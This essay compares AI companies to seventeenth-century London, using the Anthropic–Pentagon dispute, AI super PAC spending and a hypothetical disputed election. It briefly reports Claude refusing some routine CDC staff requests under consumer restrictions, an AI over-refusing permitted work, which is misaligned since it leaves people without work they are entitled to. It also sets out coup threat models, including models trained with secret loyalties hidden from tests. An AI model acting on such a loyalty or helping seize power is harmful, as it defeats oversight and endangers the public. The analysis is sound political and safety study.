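American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

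On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them six months to do so, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

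Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court in October and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to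 rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Four features of the London case

London mattered so much in 1642 because both sides needed its money and men, the king was short of money, many Londoners had private reasons to resist him, and the king and Parliament each claimed the right to command.

The American government wants the AI companies' technology. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of its designation, the official negotiating with it wrote that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April, according to news reports before Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The six months' grace is a rough measure of how dependent some agencies had become. But Charles had no substitute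 for London, whereas Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic.

The government's shortage is also milder than the king's. When Hegseth talked about alternatives to Claude, he meant other companies' models, so his department depends on private firms for this technology. But it has money to buy from them and a statute under which it can try to compel them. Charles had poor credit, and after the Petition of Right he could not lawfully force anyone to lend.

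Some people in the AI industry have clear private motives for resisting government. Investors in AI and the president of OpenAI are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs of this kind as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. These donors look quite like Hobbes's merchants, except that they object to regulation rather than taxes. Yet Leading the Future also wants the federal government to protect it from state rules by passing a single national law that overrides them. The Levant and East India merchants similarly relied on the Crown to keep out competitors. AI companies also disagree politically, as London's merchants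 did. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

There is no dispute today over who may lawfully command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about what the government could demand from a supplier, but neither doubted that Trump was president, and both argued their case before judges. Hobbes might answer that the American constitution itself creates the dispute, since the president commands the army and Congress pays for it. He would have predicted a worse outcome, but that arrangement has lasted for more than two centuries with one civil war.

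This missing feature matters more than the other three, because Londoners' money became decisive only when two authorities were asking for it. Charles was short of money and his subjects were resentful throughout the 1630s, but this led only to complaints and Hampden's lawsuit.

### Companies that tip or seize power

The strongest case for fearing the companies is about what future AI systems could do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out policy, and any of these people can refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking could remove that check.

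AI might enable a coup in three ways. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that other people then use without suspecting it. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and even established democracies are at risk.

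If this is right, an AI company could be far more powerful than the City was. Londoners gave Parliament money, officers used it to raise an army, and the army then defied the people who had paid for it. A company whose systems could do both the fighting and the administrative work would not have to trust any officers. It also might not need to seize power itself. It could decide a close contest by giving one side its best model and the other side nothing, especially in the first few weeks, which is also when Londoners' gifts had mattered most.

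However, two of Forethought's three kinds of plotter work for the state. A president with sole control of such a system would be just as dangerous as a chief executive, and might get people to go along with him more easily. The argument is a good reason to worry about anyone having exclusive control of very capable AI, but no particular reason to think that a company would have it.

AI companies and investors have also tried the older method of spending money on politics, with poor results so far. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Their largest general election bet was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans that either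 super PAC network backed in the closest races also lost.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network fully got the result it wanted. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

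Defenders of the strategy could say its real purpose is to frighten candidates. Sledge traces the model to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a huge fund and used it to punish opponents. Such a fund can work even if it is never spent, provided candidates keep quiet to avoid becoming targets. That silence would be hard to measure, but candidates in 2026 did talk about AI, and some found that attacking the industry won votes.

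These results fit Adam Smith's objection to Hobbes. They don't tell us much about coups, because a company that voters dislike will struggle to win elections but will still have its models.

### Governments with the stronger hand

The City had fortifications and thousands of militiamen in 1647, and it still surrendered to the army. AI companies have nothing comparable. Their offices, staff and data centres are within reach of the police, and they depend on the state to enforce their contracts and protect their property.

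Governments can also put heavy pressure on companies without using physical force. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The Pentagon went further and tried to turn every military contractor against Anthropic, which told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

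Judges may also defer to the government in wartime. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. On this reasoning, a company's position could be weakest in an emergency, when the government needs it most.

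This view has two difficulties. First, the government lost in California, where Judge Lin rejected nearly all of its justification. She pointed out that a company could hardly be both a saboteur and so essential that the state had to compel its services. Second, officials kept seeking the company's help while calling it a threat, which suggests that they needed it more than they admitted.

The other difficulty is that both sides depended on working courts. Anthropic could rely on its constitutional rights because officials would obey a judge, and the FTC's subpoenas have force for the same reason. If two people claimed the presidency, the company might lose its legal protection, but a subpoena from an agency whose chairman many people considered an impostor would also have less force. The City's experience suggests that the unity of those making demands matters more than legal powers, since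 Londoners could not withhold money from a united army in 1648 but could from a divided one in 1659.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Parliament's supporters thought that people who refused to pay an unlawful levy were defending the law, and the same argument could apply to AI companies. If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks whose refusal can stop a tyrant, its suppliers may be among the last people able to refuse. Anthropic's two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, fit this argument fairly well, because in both cases machines could do work that once needed many people, some of whom might have objected.

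In the 2026 dispute, though, Anthropic declined to sell a product on certain terms. It accepted the administration's right to govern, the department asked for lawful uses, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. So the dispute is not really an example of refusing an unlawful ruler, and Anthropic's refusal is much easier to defend than a company deciding who is president.

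The refusal also had little practical force once the department had the model. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly what the department was doing with Claude. Competition weakened the refusal further, since one company's restriction protects nobody if a rival will supply the same thing. Londoners withheld their taxes in 1659 through a single corporation, and the generals could not simply turn to another one.

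Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" was fair, whatever one thinks of his methods. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the department could call in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as a veto. A company that can refuse a usurper can also refuse an elected president its managers dislike, and it will probably give the same reasons in both cases.

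The London case suggests that AI companies would pose less danger by refusing to help either side than by helping the side that seems right, though refusing may still affect who wins. Citizens who sent plate to the Guildhall in 1642 helped to raise an army, and the conflict that followed ended in the king's execution, which few of them had intended. Those who withheld taxes in 1659 weakened a government without raising an army against it.

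### Borrowers instead of lenders

Londoners could hurt a government by refusing to lend to it. AI companies, by contrast, borrow heavily themselves and sell to governments, so in this respect they are closer to the people who sold Parliament food and carts.

Hegseth's ban on Anthropic's dealings with contractors gave the government more power over the company than its own purchases did, because the ban could have driven away private customers. The 2025 agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, and the company told the appeals court that it could lose far more than that.

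In a political crisis, debt could make an AI company less independent, but it could also protect the company from the government. A company with large repayments due cannot easily stop trading while an election is disputed. Its investors will usually want it to stay on good terms with whoever seems likely to win, as the City's creditors had reason to do in 1647. But a government may also be afraid to let a heavily indebted company fail, because its lenders would lose money too. A ruler who shut down a big AI company to punish it might add a financial crisis to the political one.

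### Soldiers and models

Money is only useful in a war if people will fight for it, and in 1647 Parliament's soldiers had their own reasons, including overdue wages, to defy the people who paid them. If an AI system, which is owed no wages, could do the work of soldiers and officials, its owner would not have to rely on paid people, which is how London's leaders lost control.

An obedient machine army would also undermine Hobbes's claim that a ruler's power rests on what people believe, because a ruler who had one would need far fewer people to believe in him. It would then matter most whom the machines obeyed, and why.

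Nobody can answer that with confidence for today's models. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Something like this had already happened on a small scale. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests because it was following restrictions that Anthropic had designed for the general public. Nobody had intended to obstruct the agency, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

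The two courts' findings about control conflict less than they seem to. Judge Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was on the department's systems. Any change would require a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before use. Katsas was worried about the model's design, much of which a company settles before delivery. A secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and his colleagues describe would need no remote access, so proof that a company cannot shut down a delivered model does not establish whom the model would obey. Whoever built in such a loyalty would also try to hide it from the tests. There is no evidence that Claude has one, and the government did not show that its testing was inadequate.

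An AI company may also be unable to take back a model it has already delivered, just as the City could not recall loans it had already made. The company can still withhold its next model, as the City could refuse a new loan, so its bargaining power depends partly on how quickly models improve. If each new model is much better than the last, a government that loses its supplier will soon fall behind, though this would take longer than a week.

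### Two claimants and one company

Suppose two people claim to have won a presidential election. Adams, the sitting president, controls the ministries and says the count was fraudulent. The electoral commission has certified Baker as the winner. On the same morning, both send orders to the same AI company. Adams tells it to keep every government system running and to give the interior ministry a new tool for identifying protest organisers. Baker tells it to cut off Adams's officials and open accounts for Baker's.

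This government's army runs a copy of the company's model on its own machines, on terms like those in the Anthropic case, so the company can neither turn it off nor see what soldiers ask it. The civilian ministries use a version on the company's servers, which the company can switch off at any time.

The company has no neutral option. If it obeys Baker, the civilian ministries lose their AI but the army keeps its copy. That hurts Adams badly if she depends on officials, but not much if she has the generals' support. If it obeys Adams, the interior ministry gets its list of organisers. Ignoring both orders favours Adams, because she is already in office and keeps everything she had the day before. Shutting down every account would disrupt tax collection and public health, and would leave the army as the only part of the state with a working model.

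The company's most defensible choice is probably to keep routine services running, refuse both new requests, and announce that it will obey the courts. This denies Adams the tool that would most help her stay in office by force, without making the company's managers judges of the election. But it requires the courts to decide quickly and agree with one another. Charles lost his capital in a week in January 1642, whereas the first rulings on the merits in the Anthropic litigation took more than five months. The two courts in that litigation also reached opposite results, although under different laws.

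In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that subjects owe obedience for as long as the sovereign can protect them. Under this rule, it seems the company should obey whichever claimant can keep order, but that may be whichever claimant the company obeys. The rule is therefore circular, and little help, for anyone powerful enough to affect the outcome. Londoners had the same problem in the summer of 1642, when the lord mayor proclaimed the king's order to raise troops and the City's militia committee answered to Parliament.

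The company's decision might not last, either. Adams could send police to the data centre. Baker's supporters on the board could dismiss the chief executive, much as the king's opponents captured the City from within. A competitor could offer the interior ministry the tool this company refused to build, and engineers at either company could walk out.

How the model was trained would also affect the result. A model trained to follow whoever holds the account would work for Adams until someone closed her officials' accounts. One trained to put the company's instructions first would do what the chief executive decided, at least on the company's own servers. A model trained to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately would have to judge which claimant was doing so, mostly from what Adams's and Baker's officials told it. The company would have chosen between these designs months earlier,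 before anyone knew who the claimants would be, and it could not change the army's copy once the crisis had begun.
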